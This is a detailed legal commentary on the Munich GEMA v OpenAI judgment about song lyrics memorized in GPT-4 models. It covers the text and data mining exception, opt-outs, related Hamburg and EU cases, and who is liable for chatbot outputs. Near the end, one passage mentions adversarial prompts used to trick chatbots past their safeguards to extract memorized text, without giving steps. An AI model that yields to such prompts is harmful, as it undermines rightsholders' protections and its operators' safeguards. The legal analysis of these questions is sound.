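OpenAI has not released the weights of GPT-4 or GPT-4o, so the ruling directly concerned copies that OpenAI itself controlled. The judges held the two companies responsible because they provide the models, and OpenAI did not separately dispute its responsibility for the copies inside the models. OpenAI ran its models on servers at several locations in the European Economic Area, including one in Germany. By the judges' reasoning, installing a model on a German server makes a new copy there, so a developer could not avoid German law just by training the model abroad.

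Releasing a model's weights openly creates many more of these copies. The developer makes one when it uploads the weights, the hosting site stores another, and each person who downloads them makes one more. Lemley and Cooper think this exposes open developers to greater potential damages than companies that keep their weights private. They see no good policy reason for the difference, but think it follows from applying the law strictly.

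A site that hosts a model's weights might also be making the lyrics available to the public. The Munich judges did not decide this for weights, but they cited Sesing-Wagenpfeil's view that a copy may not be publicly accessible if the work in it is hard to perceive. That view could help a site if only an expert can extract the lyric, but it would be a poor defense if anyone can download the model and get the chorus by asking for it.

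People who download a model usually cannot tell which works it has memorized. Lemley and Cooper report that testing about 0.1% of the books in the Books3 collection on Meta's Llama models took more than a year of computing time on graphics processors. A German company that did not know what its model had memorized could still face an injunction, because a rightsholder can obtain one without proving fault. Damages require intent or negligence, but a company that keeps using a model after receiving evidence like GEMA's would find it hard to deny both.

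A user may change a model's weights by fine-tuning it or by storing its parameters with less numerical precision so that it runs on a smaller computer. If the lyric can still be recovered from the new version, that version contains a copy too. The changes may have made the lyric unrecoverable, in which case the new version may not contain a copy, so a claimant would have to test it separately.

Someone who only uses a chatbot through a website or programming interface does not copy the weights, because they stay on the provider's servers. The text of an answer can still raise copyright questions.

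In Britain, the High Court's ruling currently protects people who import a model that contains no copies of the works in dispute. It gives them less protection if somebody proves that a particular work is in the weights. If Getty wins its appeal, British law could become stricter than the Munich ruling in one respect, because a model trained abroad might be an infringing copy even if it has memorized nothing. An importer or commercial user would still be liable only if they knew, or had reason to believe, that the model was an infringing copy.

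## Whether the text and data mining exception covers it

A memorized lyric infringes copyright only if no exception permits the copy. OpenAI relied mainly on the exception for text and data mining in section 44b UrhG and Article 4 of the DSM Directive. The Munich judges accepted that this exception applies to AI training, but held that it does not cover lyrics that remain in the finished model. The ruling therefore does not ban training on protected works.

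### What the exception requires

Section 44b lets a developer copy digital works for text and data mining, meaning automated analysis to obtain information, without asking or paying. It sets these conditions:

- The work is lawfully accessible.
- The copy serves text and data mining.
- The developer deletes the copy once the analysis no longer requires it.
- The rightsholder has not opted out. For works online, an opt-out counts only if it is machine-readable.

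The exception permits only copying, so it could not have helped OpenAI against the claim that ChatGPT's answers made the lyrics available to the public. OpenAI also never explained how the copies in those answers were supposed to serve data mining.

### Compiling, training and using

To apply these conditions, LG München I divided the life of a model into three phases, following the Regional Court of Hamburg and a 2016 article by the legal scholar Spindler. In phase 1, the developer gathers the training material and makes it machine-readable. In phase 2, it trains the model by analyzing that material. In phase 3, people enter prompts and the trained model produces outputs.

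When a crawler downloads a web page with the words of "Atemlos", software converts the page into another format and a computer loads the result into its working memory. Each of these three steps makes a copy, and the judges assigned such preparatory copies to phase 1. The training program then analyzes the text and adjusts the model's parameters. This makes another copy only if the parameters end up containing the lyric itself, rather than just general information such as which words commonly go together.

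| What happens | Does the exception permit it if nobody has opted out? | And after a valid opt-out? |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1: copying works to compile the training data | Yes | No |
| Phase 2: extracting information from the works | No permission necessary | No permission necessary |
| Phase 2: leaving a memorized work in the model | No | No |
| Phase 3: returning the work in an answer | No | No |

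The last column follows from the statute, since the judges never reached the opt-out.

Under the judges' reasoning, the analysis in phase 2 needs no exception, because copyright does not protect the uncreative information in a work. They objected only to the copy that training left behind. Short accounts of the ruling often don't separate the analysis from the copy, as the two rows for phase 2 do. Meese writes that the exception does not cover the training phase, and an editor's headnote printed above the judgment gives the same impression.

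### Why the exception reaches AI training

German scholars disagree about whether the exception applies to AI training, and GEMA doubted that it applies to language models, but the judges sided with OpenAI on this point. They cited a European Commission paper of April 2018, *Artificial Intelligence for Europe*, as evidence that the EU legislature knew data was being used to train models. Even if it had not known, the directive's recitals support the same conclusion, because they say that data mining should help people develop new applications and technologies and that the rules should be fit for the future. The official explanation of section 44b also expressly mentions machine learning as a basic technology for AI.

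The judges also explained why authors receive no payment under the exception, and their reasoning later counted against OpenAI. They said a preparatory copy only lets a machine analyze the work, so it does not affect the author's interest in exploiting it.

### Why the lyrics in the model fall outside it

OpenAI argued that if the law permits training, it must also permit every copy that training produces. It compared the analysis with a person's enjoyment of a work, which copyright does not restrict. It also said that any copies in a model were temporary because they lasted only while the model was in operation.

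The judges held that memorizing a lyric is not data mining. A developer may analyze even fairly subtle features of language, such as word choice, range of expression and repetition, and store what it learns in the model's parameters. But they found that training had also copied the nine lyrics themselves into the parameters.

The judges also held that the copies did not serve the purpose the law requires. Article 4 covers copies made "for the purposes of text and data mining", and a lyric in a finished model serves no further analysis. OpenAI weakened its position by saying that its models were not designed to regenerate training data. This meant that any copies were unintended, and an unintended copy is hard to describe as made for a purpose. They added that the result would have been the same if OpenAI had intended the copies.

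Suppose a company scans ten thousand novels to count how often each word occurs, then publishes the statistics. The exception covers the scans. If a software error leaves a whole chapter of one novel in the published file, the exception does not cover publishing that chapter, even though the same process produced it.

The duty to delete also suggests that the exception does not cover memorization, although the judges did not rely on this point. If a model cannot unlearn a text, as OpenAI said, its developer can hardly comply with that duty except by shutting down the whole model years later, which would be a strange way to comply.

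OpenAI's remaining argument was that the exception should be read broadly to encourage innovation. The judges thought the exception's clear wording ruled this out, and they pointed to recitals that call for a high level of copyright protection.

The judges also refused to extend the exception by analogy. A court may apply a rule to a situation the legislature overlooked, but only if the gap was unplanned and the interests at stake are comparable. The judges were willing to assume such a gap, since the legislature may not have been aware of memorization, but they found that the interests differed. Preparatory copies don't affect the author's market, whereas lyrics that can be retrieved from the model damage it, and under the exception the author would get nothing in return. The author would also bear the whole risk of memorization, even though it arises entirely on the developer's side.

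One of the judges' supporting arguments is weak. They cited recital 17 of the directive, which describes the harm to rightsholders as "minimal". But under that recital, the harm is minimal because the exception it describes is limited to scientific research, so it is weak evidence about commercial data mining. The judges' argument about who should bear the risk does not depend on this recital.

### If nobody can prevent memorization

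The judges went further in one sentence, writing that the exception does not cover training models on protected works if the state of the art offers no way to prevent memorization. Elsewhere they recorded as undisputed that researchers have no complete solution for keeping training text out of a model's answers. Taken literally, these two statements together would put almost all training of large models on protected works outside the exception.

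A simple calculation shows how little would be left. If each of $N$ protected works has the same independent probability $q$ of being memorized, the probability that the model memorizes none of them is

$$P_0 = (1 - q)^N$$

With 10 million works and a one-in-a-million chance of memorizing each, the probability $P_0$ that the model memorizes none of them is about 1 in 22,000. If a single memorized work disqualified the whole training run from the exception, the developer could practically never rely on it.

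The law firm De Bandt comes close to this reading in *GEMA vs. OpenAI*, where it writes that the exception no longer applies once a model memorizes protected works. That is hard to reconcile with the rest of the judgment, where the judges say that the exception covers copies made to prepare a training corpus. The judgment fits better with a narrower reading, under which a memorized copy is unlawful even if the developer could not have avoided it, but the preparatory copies of all the other works remain lawful. The order against OpenAI is consistent with this, because it forbids copying the nine lyrics in language models and does not mention training in general. The broad sentence was also unnecessary for the result, so the Higher Regional Court could uphold the judgment without adopting it.

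### Whether an accident should defeat the exception

OpenAI has a serious objection even to the narrower reading. A developer could use only lawfully accessible pages, respect every opt-out and delete its dataset on time, and still infringe copyright because the model memorized a chorus that appeared on too many websites. The developer cannot know in advance which texts the model will memorize. The EU wanted to encourage new technology, but permission to train is of little use to a company that may not use the resulting model.

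But the exception does retain most of its practical value. Without it, a developer copying works in the EU would generally need consent for every protected page it collected, including the great majority that no model will ever recite. For those works, a developer that meets the conditions owes nobody anything. (GEMA put the memorized share at no less than 1% of training data.)

The best reason not to extend the exception further is that it doesn't require developers to pay rightsholders. The legislature let developers copy for free because it assumed that the copies would not compete with the works. A chatbot that gives anyone the words of "Über den Wolken" on request does compete with licensed sources of the lyric. Extending the exception to that situation without requiring payment would give developers a free use that the legislature did not account for when it allowed free copying.

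Developers also have more influence over the risk than authors do. They choose the data and can remove duplicates, test the model or buy licences. Authors can opt out, but GEMA pointed out that they rarely learn that a developer is using their work.

The objection is stronger for a passage that a model would produce only once in 100,000 attempts. Such a passage harms nobody's sales, so the judges' argument about exploitation hardly applies. Their argument about purpose still applies, because memorizing such a passage serves data mining no better than memorizing a famous chorus. If courts want to spare developers in these cases, they will probably have to find that the model contains no copy, because the exception as the Munich judges read it does not exempt harmless copies.

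### Why GEMA's opt-out made no difference

An opt-out only withdraws permission that the exception would otherwise give. The exception did not cover the memorized lyrics, so OpenAI needed consent whether or not GEMA's opt-out was valid, and the judges did not have to decide whether it was.

The opt-out would have been decisive for the phase 1 copies, but GEMA did not include those in its suit. A likely reason is that German copyright law covers copying in Germany, and OpenAI may well have compiled its training data elsewhere. OpenAI did, however, make the finished models available on servers in locations that included Germany.

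In a case about phase 1, a valid opt-out would help a rightsholder more than proof of memorization. Without having to extract any text from the model, the rightsholder would only need to show that the developer copied the work despite the opt-out, in a place where EU law applies.

The arguments in Munich suggest that such a case would take a lot of work. OpenAI said it had respected robots.txt files, which it called the accepted market standard. It said each lyric came from a page with no such file, or with one that did not exclude CCBot, the crawler for Common Crawl, a free collection of web data. GEMA answered with screenshots showing opt-outs on most of the sites OpenAI had named.

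GEMA and OpenAI also disagreed about the burden of proof. GEMA wanted OpenAI to show for every source that no valid opt-out existed, arguing that each source involved a separate act of copying. OpenAI replied that nobody could reasonably expect it to list every source, and that GEMA should supervise its own licensees. A court would have to decide these points and establish when OpenAI copied each lyric, since GEMA's members did not expressly authorize GEMA to opt out for them until May 2022.

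### The LAION decisions in Hamburg

Two courts in Hamburg did have to consider what a machine-readable opt-out is. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a non-profit association that published a free dataset of almost six billion image links with descriptions. LAION had downloaded the images to check that they matched their descriptions, including one of Kneschke's from a picture agency's website. The agency's terms of use, written in ordinary English, prohibited the use of automated programs to download or scrape its content.

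The Regional Court of Hamburg dismissed the claim on 27 September 2024 (310 O 227/23). It held that LAION's copying served scientific research and was lawful under section 60d UrhG, which rightsholders cannot override with an opt-out. The court therefore did not need to decide whether section 44b also applied, but it was inclined to accept the agency's terms as machine-readable, reasoning that software can now understand ordinary language.

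On 10 December 2025, a month after the Munich judgment, the Higher Regional Court of Hamburg dismissed Kneschke's appeal (5 U 104/24). It held that LAION could rely on section 44b as well as on the research exception. It was stricter about the opt-out, which it held counts only if technology could process it when the copying took place. Kneschke had not shown that software in 2021 could interpret and act on terms written in ordinary language.

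GEMA's website notice might be enough under the lower court's approach. Under the appeal court's approach, its effect would depend on the date of the crawl and on evidence about the software available then. GEMA would probably struggle for the early years. Rightsholders who control a website are safer using a technical signal such as robots.txt.

The Hamburg and Munich decisions are consistent on training. LAION's downloads belong to phase 1, where the Munich judges also accept the exception. Neither Hamburg court had to decide whether a trained model contained Kneschke's photograph.

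### Research, incidental use and consent

OpenAI also claimed the research exception. It argued that its parent organization had always been a non-profit and carried out scientific research, so the whole group qualified, regardless of the subsidiaries' commercial purposes. The judges disagreed because a body that pursues commercial purposes counts as a research organization only if it reinvests all its profits in research or has a state-recognized mandate in the public interest, and OpenAI had not claimed to meet either condition.

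The judges did not discuss the argument about the group in detail. It looks weak, since the defendants were the companies that offered ChatGPT to customers, while LAION gave its dataset away. Even research status would probably not have protected OpenAI, because section 60d also covers only copies made for text and data mining.

OpenAI next argued that the lyrics were incidental to the training dataset as a whole. Section 57 UrhG lets people copy a work that is an insignificant accessory to the main subject, such as a poster in the background of a film scene. The judges answered that the provision requires a main work, and that OpenAI had not explained why a dataset should count as one.

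This may be too strict, because the underlying EU rule refers to including a work in "other material", which need not be a work itself. Even so, GEMA was complaining about copies in the models, and it is hard to describe a lyric as an insignificant accessory when users can call it up on its own by typing the title.

Finally, OpenAI argued that the rightsholders had consented by letting the lyrics go online without technical protection. German law recognizes implied consent of this kind. In 2010 the Federal Court of Justice held that people who post pictures on the open web without blocking search engines have to accept thumbnails in the search results. The consent extends to uses that are customary in the circumstances, and OpenAI said these had included developing large language models since 2018.

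GEMA denied that the lyrics were online with the rightsholders' permission, and the judges found that OpenAI had not proved they were. In any case, the judges did not consider AI training a use that rightsholders had to expect, least of all when it left copies in the model. OpenAI had called the regurgitation of training data a "rare bug", and an author cannot be expected to foresee and accept a fault that the developer is trying to fix.

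That reasoning will become less convincing for recent uploads, because most people who publish online today know that AI companies collect web pages. The judges also argued that if merely posting a work meant consenting to copies beyond those needed for data mining, the limits parliament wrote into section 44b would be pointless, and this argument will last longer.

### The refusal to ask the EU Court of Justice

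The Munich chamber saw no need to refer the case to the Court of Justice, because it thought the exception clearly did not apply and a Hungarian case on AI training, *Like Company v Google* (C-250/25), was already pending there. GEMA warned that the Hungarian court's questions described the technology imprecisely. The judges were convinced that the Court of Justice would still understand the core problem, training a model on protected material, and give a well-founded answer.

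That confidence now looks optimistic. Like Company, which runs several Hungarian web portals, is suing Google over its chatbot Gemini. It accuses Google of using its articles for training and of repeatedly reproducing them in Gemini's answers between 13 June 2023 and 31 May 2024. It bases its claim on a separate right that EU law gives press publishers over the online use of their publications. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* that Like Company confirmed at the hearing that it was not claiming copyright in the articles.

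Its example is an article of 21 July 2023 about a singer named Kozsó, who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. When a user asked for a summary, Gemini described a special pool 25 metres long, 15 metres wide and 5 metres deep that would hold 1,000 cubic metres of water. None of this was in the article. (A pool of that size would hold 1,875.)

According to the Court of Justice of the EU's press release *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), the Hungarian court asked four questions. Two were whether training falls under the publisher's exclusive reproduction right and whether the text and data mining exception permits it. The others were whether the chatbot's answers can infringe the publisher's reproduction right or its right of making available to the public.

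Advocates General propose solutions to the Court's judges. On 3 November 2026 one of them, Maciej Szpunar, recommended rejecting both questions about training as hypothetical (*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026). His reasons were that nothing indicated Google had trained its models on Like Company's articles, and that training is not an "online use" of a press publication. He still discussed training, but warned that some of his views on the hypothetical questions were provisional.

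He concluded that training involves acts of reproduction, but that the text and data mining exception generally permits it. He thought the exception did not have to be read more narrowly to satisfy the three-step test, which confines copyright exceptions to special cases that neither conflict with the normal exploitation of a work nor unreasonably harm the rightsholder.

The exception would still let publishers opt out, as Rijo notes, and would require developers to have lawful access to the works. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *EuGH-Gutachten* that this requirement excludes obviously illegal sources such as pirate sites. It could matter for song lyrics because GEMA says it never licensed the nine texts for online use, so a crawler may have found them on sites that had no permission to show them. However, an ordinary lyrics site is less obviously illegal than a library of pirated books.

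None of this directly contradicts the Munich ruling. The Munich judges also accept that the exception applies to training, and a general rule that training is lawful does not settle what happens when a particular work stays in the model. OpenAI can still cite the Opinion on appeal, since it supports a broader reading of the exception than the Munich chamber's.

Most of Szpunar's advice concerns answers based on articles that Gemini retrieves from the web in real time, whereas ChatGPT produced the lyrics in GEMA's test without searching online. For live retrieval, Szpunar proposed that whether the reproduction right is infringed should depend on how the chatbot reached the article and what it did with it. Getting around a paywall can infringe the right, as can an answer that reuses the article's form of expression so recognizably that the reader no longer needs the original. Anyone may still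 report the facts in an article.

If Gemini's answers systematically reuse the wording in this way, they generally also infringe the right of making available. The provider is responsible if such uses are inherent in its business model or if it has not taken credible and effective measures against them. Rijo reports that Like Company's dolphin example probably fails this test.

Google also argued that publishers who leave their articles freely accessible implicitly license chatbots to reuse them, but Szpunar rejected this. His conclusion concerns live retrieval, not training, but it is consistent with the Munich judges' refusal to infer consent from the presence of lyrics online.

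The competition scholar Thibault Schrepel criticizes the Opinion's economic assumptions in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes* (2026). He counts 34 premises about the market, 18 of them without a source. The central premise is that publishers can bargain with companies like Google, but Schrepel says no competition authority has found that they can. His criticism also matters for opt-outs, because withholding permission brings in money only if the developer needs the work enough to pay for it.

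As of early December 2026, the Court of Justice had not given judgment in the Hungarian case. Cornelißen notes that it often follows its Advocates General. If it follows Szpunar on admissibility, it will give no binding answer about training or memorized lyrics. The Higher Regional Court of Munich could then refer its own questions in the OpenAI appeal. If that case reaches the Federal Court of Justice and the meaning of Article 4 is still in doubt, the Federal Court will generally have to refer the question to the Court of Justice.

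## Who is responsible for lyrics in a chatbot's answer

GEMA's claim over ChatGPT's answers does not depend on whether the models contain copies of the lyrics. Each of the nine answers contained at least one error, so the judges had to decide whether an inaccurate answer still copies the lyric. They also had to decide whether OpenAI or the user was responsible for the answers.

### Answers that mix genuine and invented lines

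LG München I applied a test from the Court of Justice, asking whether at least one original element of each lyric was recognizable in the answer. An element is original if it reflects the writer's own creative choices. The judges also cited a May 2025 opinion on furniture design, in which an Advocate General explained that the details that make a work unique are decisive, not the overall impression.

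Under this test, genuine lines still count when they appear alongside invented ones. Someone who copies a chorus and adds a poor verse has still copied the chorus, even if the result seems like a different song overall.

OpenAI argued that the altered versions kept sufficient distance from the originals. Section 23 UrhG allows a new work that keeps sufficient distance from an older one, and German courts traditionally tested this by asking whether the borrowed features fade beside the new work's own. GEMA replied that EU law does not permit this rule, and that only a human creation could benefit from it. The judges did not have to rule on these objections, because they found that none of the answers kept sufficient distance.

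OpenAI wanted the court to judge each answer separately, but the judges treated the whole exchange about "36 Grad" as a single output. Separate assessment would probably not have helped OpenAI, because the court would then have considered the exact chorus without the invented verse.

Copyright law allows two people to write the same text by coincidence, which German lawyers call double creation (*Doppelschöpfung*). OpenAI said that its models generate text independently and that the standards for human double creation do not fit them. The judges rejected this because the models had been trained on the lyrics and had memorized them, so any match was not a coincidence.

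### How short a passage can be

OpenAI argued that fragments like those from "36 Grad" and "Männer" are too short for copyright to protect. The judges examined each fragment and found that it qualified as part of a work.

The chorus of "36 Grad" has 25 words. The judges pointed to its four lines of eight to ten syllables, rhymed in pairs, with a repeated opening. They also said it evokes summer, music and dancing, and presents the heat as something to enjoy. One line works as both a command and a wish, and another reverses a common saying about how hard life is.

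The passage from "Männer" has only 15 words, in four parallel lines that each start with the title word and continue with something men do or need. The judges saw the plain, almost slogan-like language as a deliberate device. They also found originality in the tension between outward strength and inner fragility, and in an image of men that departs from stereotypes.

EU law sets no minimum length for copyright protection. In *Infopaq*, a 2009 case about newspaper articles, the Court of Justice held that an extract of 11 words can be protected if it expresses the author's own intellectual creation.

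The finding is more convincing for "36 Grad" than for "Männer". Copyright protects wording, not ideas, and much of what the judges admired in "Männer" is the idea that men are both strong and fragile. That leaves the choice of four short statements and their parallel arrangement, and four of the 15 words are "Männer". This may be enough, because very short poems can be original, but another court could apply the same test and disagree. Guadamuz accepts on TechnoLlama that the test concerns quality rather than quantity, but doubts that courts elsewhere will necessarily treat such short passages as substantial.

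The Court of Justice has not yet ruled on how this test works for AI-generated text. Mezei, Kretschmer and colleagues (2026), in *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling*, describe the Hungarian case against Google as an opportunity to develop an infringement test for AI outputs, but urge the Court to be cautious. If the Higher Regional Court finds the passage from "Männer" too slight, GEMA would lose its claim over that answer but could still win on the other eight.

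### Making the lyrics available to the public

The judges found that OpenAI had also made the lyrics available to the public. Offering access is enough for this, and OpenAI offered it by operating the models and the chatbot. The public has to be a fairly large and indeterminate number of people. ChatGPT met this requirement because anyone with an internet connection could use it, and limited use did not require an account.

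If a work is already online with permission, a second communication must also either use a different technical method or reach a new public, meaning people the rightsholder did not have in mind when authorizing the first one. The judges said that ChatGPT would reach a new public even if the lyrics had been online with permission, because copying a text from one website to another without consent already does so. They thought this applied all the more to a language model.

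OpenAI's main objection was that it held nothing ready for users to retrieve. *Copyright in Formaldehyde*, the Wolters Kluwer blog post, similarly argues that nobody can open a model's weights and read a song. Google made the same argument before the Court of Justice. According to Hong's Courthouse News report on the hearing, Google's lawyer said that Gemini constructs text probabilistically and does not retrieve stored passages. But when a judge asked about memorization, the lawyer acknowledged that nobody can completely rule it out in statistical systems.

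OpenAI added that the content a service offers has to match the content it delivers, and that random word choice prevents this match. The Munich judges answered that making a work available is a non-physical use, so no physical copy has to be ready for the user. They considered small deviations irrelevant because the possibility of access is enough.

A live broadcast communicates a concert to the public without any recording, but on-demand access requires something that people can call up whenever they like. A better argument for on-demand access here is that a plain question brought up the lyric, which remains true even if an appeal court decides that the weights are not a copy. *Generative AI and the scope of EU copyright law* (2025) also argues that giving out AI-generated text through public interfaces may trigger the broader right of communication to the public.

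Text that rarely appears raises the same difficulty here as it does for the copy in the model. The judges set no minimum probability for "the possibility of access", though the phrase can hardly include every probability above zero. If a plain question returns a chorus half the time, someone who asks three times has an 87.5% chance of seeing it, and it is natural to say that the public has access. If the chorus appears once in a thousand answers, a user would have to ask about 693 times for an even chance of seeing it.

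### Copies on the user's device and in the chat history

When ChatGPT displays an answer, the user's device holds the text in its working memory. For registered users, OpenAI also saves the conversation on its cloud servers so they can return to it later. The judges treated both as reproductions.

EU law exempts some temporary technical copies, but OpenAI did not invoke that exemption for the answers. It would not have helped much with the chat history, which exists to save the text.

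OpenAI also gives users public links to their chats, and search engines can index them, so a lyric in a shared chat can reach people who never asked ChatGPT for it. The judges did not base their finding on these links. In a case based on them, the user who chose to share the chat would be at least partly responsible.

### Control over the act

OpenAI argued that the user alone makes these copies, because the prompt determines the content and starts the automated process. German courts decide who is liable for copying under principles borrowed from criminal law, which distinguish perpetrators from accomplices. The maker of a copy is whoever technically produces it. The judges therefore asked who controlled the act (*Tatherrschaft*) and found that OpenAI did.

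The judges held that typing a prompt triggers the copying but does not by itself make the user the copier. They reasoned that before anyone typed a question, OpenAI had selected the lyrics as training data, trained the models on them and designed the architecture, and that it was responsible for the memorization. The users in GEMA's test asked short, open questions that did not supply the content. The judges reached the same result on making the lyrics available to the public. They traced those infringements to "systemic causes" and held that OpenAI itself gave the public access.

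A user who asks a chatbot for the lyrics to "Atemlos" does not become the person who copied them, just as a customer who asks a shop for a pirated film does not become the person who made the copy. The user still contributes by choosing the song, since someone who never asks for it is unlikely to receive it.

The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) notes that the Munich court directly addressed responsibility for infringing answers, unlike the courts in *Getty Images v Stability AI* and the American case *Kadrey v Meta*. Conventus Law reports that the Munich court has since also prohibited copying and communication through Suno's outputs.

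### Radio recorders, marketplaces and hosting platforms

OpenAI wanted the court to adjust its liability, as other courts had done for search engines and platforms. The company described ChatGPT as a universal tool. The judges compared ChatGPT with several services whose operators do not count as direct infringers.

An internet radio recorder is an online service that records songs from web radio for a customer. In June 2024 the Federal Court of Justice treated the customer as the maker of the recording, because the service only supplied the equipment for a private copy. The recorded music comes from a radio station, whereas ChatGPT's words came from OpenAI's own models, which the Munich judges said are not recording devices.

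In October 2024 the Federal Court held that the operator of an online marketplace was not responsible for the content of offers in which the sellers wrote the text and chose the pictures. OpenAI, by contrast, had shaped the content of its models.

Hosting platforms such as YouTube store what their users upload. The Court of Justice treats such a platform as communicating a work to the public only if additional factors are present, especially that the platform plays a central role and acts deliberately. The Munich judges explained that these factors extend liability to intermediaries, so a company that gives the public access directly cannot defend itself by arguing that they are absent.

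The judges added that OpenAI would be liable even if the factors applied, because it played a central role, made money from the service, and had known since at least 2021 that its models memorize training data. ChatGPT was also very easy to use, because people could type what they wanted without searching through folders or menus.

In all these comparisons, somebody other than the operator supplied the protected content. OpenAI could reply that the lyrics also came from other people's websites, and that collecting a large part of the web barely counts as "selecting" content. But YouTube does not turn its users' videos into a product that reproduces them on request. GEMA similarly argued that a chatbot's answer replaces the source, whereas a search engine sends the user to it.

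Guadamuz strongly disagrees with holding OpenAI responsible instead of the user, but does not explain why, and expects the point to be contested on appeal. OpenAI's best argument may be that it cannot know what an answer will contain until the model generates it, and that it takes many measures to keep the model from repeating memorized text. The judges gave these measures no weight when they identified the direct infringer.

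A provider's countermeasures might matter more under the approach that Szpunar recommended a year later for live retrieval, which takes them into account. If the Court of Justice adopts that approach, and later courts extend it to memorized text, OpenAI could point out that ChatGPT refused when Guadamuz asked it for "Über den Wolken" after the judgment. This defense would be harder to make for GPT-4 and GPT-4o, because plain questions got past whatever safeguards they had.

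### Three prompts compared

The judges accepted that a user who provokes an output might take control over the act from OpenAI, but they did not define provocation. The table applies their reasoning to three prompts, assuming web search is off.

| Prompt | How much of the returned lyric the user supplies | Who is probably responsible |
|---|---|---|
| A request for the words of "Über den Wolken" | 3 of about 75 words | OpenAI, as the judges held |
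| The first half of a lyric, with a request for the rest | Half, if the answer repeats the pasted text | OpenAI for the new half; the judges did not decide this |
| OpenAI's 13-part riddle | All 13 words, each hidden in a task | The user |

The riddle is the clearest case of provocation, although the judges discussed it only as evidence and did not rule on who would be liable for the result.

A prompt that contains half a lyric is a harder case. If ChatGPT continues the lyric correctly, the new words come from the model, and OpenAI's responsibility for them should not depend on how the user introduced the song. But repeating the pasted half gives nobody new access, because the user already has it. If the user only asks ChatGPT to correct the spelling, every word comes from the user, and the service looks much more like a recorder.

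According to IP Stars, the Hungarian court asked the Court of Justice whether the provider makes the copy when the user's instruction matches the protected text or refers to it. Those two situations deserve different answers, because a user who pastes in the lyrics has already supplied the text, while one who types a title only refers to it.

Some prompts contain none of the lyric but take considerable effort, such as adversarial prompts that trick a chatbot into ignoring its safeguards. According to Taylor Wessing, an expert in *Kadrey v Meta* used adversarial prompts and could not get any model to return more than 50 words and punctuation marks from the plaintiffs' books. The Munich judges stressed both that GEMA's prompts were simple and that they supplied no content. An adversarial prompt that contains none of the lyric also supplies no content, but it is not simple, so the ruling does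 not settle who would be responsible for the answer.

For the copying claim, the source of the words seems the better criterion, because a prompting trick can only extract a lyric the model has already memorized. Ease of access matters more for the making-available claim, because a lyric that only a specialist can extract is hardly available to the public. OpenAI can clearly be liable even if the user steers the chatbot somewhat, since GEMA's lawyers had told their custom assistants to act as experts in song lyrics and the judges still considered the prompts simple.

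The ruling also leaves open whether a company that builds its own chatbot on OpenAI's models is responsible for lyrics in the chatbot's answers. Such a company does not choose the training data, which suggests that OpenAI keeps control over the copying. But the company gives its customers access to the lyrics, so GEMA could accuse it of making them available. A user who posts lyrics from ChatGPT on a public website also makes them available, regardless of who was responsible for the answer.

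### Quotation, pastiche and private copying

OpenAI argued that exceptions covered the answers even if it was responsible for them. The judges rejected each one.

Under section 51 UrhG, a quotation must serve a purpose such as explaining a statement, defending an opinion or engaging intellectually with the quoted work. The judges said language models are structurally incapable of pursuing such a purpose. That reason is broader than necessary, since it would have been enough to say that ChatGPT returned the lyrics without discussing them. A chatbot can write an essay about "Männer" that quotes a line to support a point, and the relevant purpose could be that of the company or person responsible for the text.

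The pastiche exception in section 51a requires artistic engagement with an earlier work. The judges held that a model has no personality to express artistically, and that GEMA's prompts had no artistic content. The second reason is more convincing, because someone who asks for a song's lyrics is not trying to create anything. Under that reasoning, the exception could still apply when a user asks for a parody or an imitation.

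Section 53 allows private copying, but only by natural persons for private, non-commercial use. The OpenAI defendants are companies, and the judges considered the scale of their copying incompatible with the reasons for the exception. The question of control was important to OpenAI because, if the user were the maker of the copy, someone asking for a lyric at home might be able to rely on section 53. GEMA pointed out that business users could not. Even for private users, the exception would not cover making the lyrics available to the public.

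The court rejected the implied consent argument for the chatbot's answers too, because rightsholders do not have to expect a chatbot to return their lyrics when given a simple prompt.

### Altered lyrics under the writers' names

GEMA lost one claim, in which it asked the court to forbid OpenAI from attributing the altered lyrics to the original lyricists. GEMA argued that this attribution was a false statement of fact that violated the lyricists' general right of personality, which German courts derive from the constitution's protection of human dignity and personal freedom.

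For "36 Grad" and "Junge", the claim failed immediately because ChatGPT had named the bands that perform the songs, not the writers. For the other seven, the judges held that this right protects people against having someone else's work attributed to them, as in a 1989 Federal Court case about forged paintings bearing Emil Nolde's name. ChatGPT's answers were altered versions of the lyricists' own works, so the right did not apply.

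GEMA's success in showing that the lyrics were recognizable counted against it on this point, because an answer that clearly contained the original lyric was harder to describe as somebody else's text.

The judges also noted that the attributions affected only the writers' professional lives, where the right of personality gives weaker protection. A violation in this area would require serious consequences, such as stigmatization or social exclusion, and the judges found none.

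This reasoning is less satisfying for an answer like the one for "Männer", which combined 15 genuine words with invented text. A reader would assume that Grönemeyer wrote all of it. If a chatbot invented an entire song and credited it to Grönemeyer, the answer would contain no protected lyrics, but it would fit the judges' description of a false attribution much better.

As a fallback, GEMA relied on section 13 UrhG, which lets authors decide whether and how their names appear on their works. The judges saw no need for a separate ban on naming the writers, because OpenAI was already forbidden to use the altered lyrics. They said such a ban would matter when an author must accept the altered version or wants to, for instance after granting a licence. For the same reason, they did not decide whether the altered answers also distorted the lyrics in violation of section 14. A writer who licenses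 lyrics to OpenAI could still have reason to raise both points if ChatGPT adds invented verses.

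## What the court ordered and how a developer could comply

The court issued separate injunctions against the copies inside OpenAI's models and against the lyrics in ChatGPT's answers. A filter that stops ChatGPT from reciting "Atemlos" could satisfy the second injunction, but it would leave the lyrics in the model.

The model injunction forbids both OpenAI companies to reproduce all or part of the nine lyrics in language models without GEMA's consent, or to have anyone else do so. The output injunction forbids them to reproduce the lyrics or make them available to the public in a chatbot's answers, and it expressly covers altered versions. Each breach can bring a fine of up to €250,000 or detention of up to six months. GEMA would have to apply for these penalties and show that OpenAI was at fault, and any fine would go to the state.

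The injunction covers "language models", although Klos (2025), in *Open AI must pay GEMA licence fee for ChatGPT*, writes that the ruling applies only to the older ones. The injunction cites GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the only models the judges examined, as the places where the infringement happened. German injunctions generally extend to later acts that are the same in substance. If GEMA could prove that a newer model has memorized "Atemlos", it would have a good argument for a fine without a new lawsuit.

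OpenAI had objected that the terms "in part" and "altered versions" were too vague for it to know what the court was forbidding. The judges replied that nobody could list every possible fragment in advance, and that OpenAI could use the infringements in the exhibits as a guide.

### Disclosure, damages and the €4,620.70

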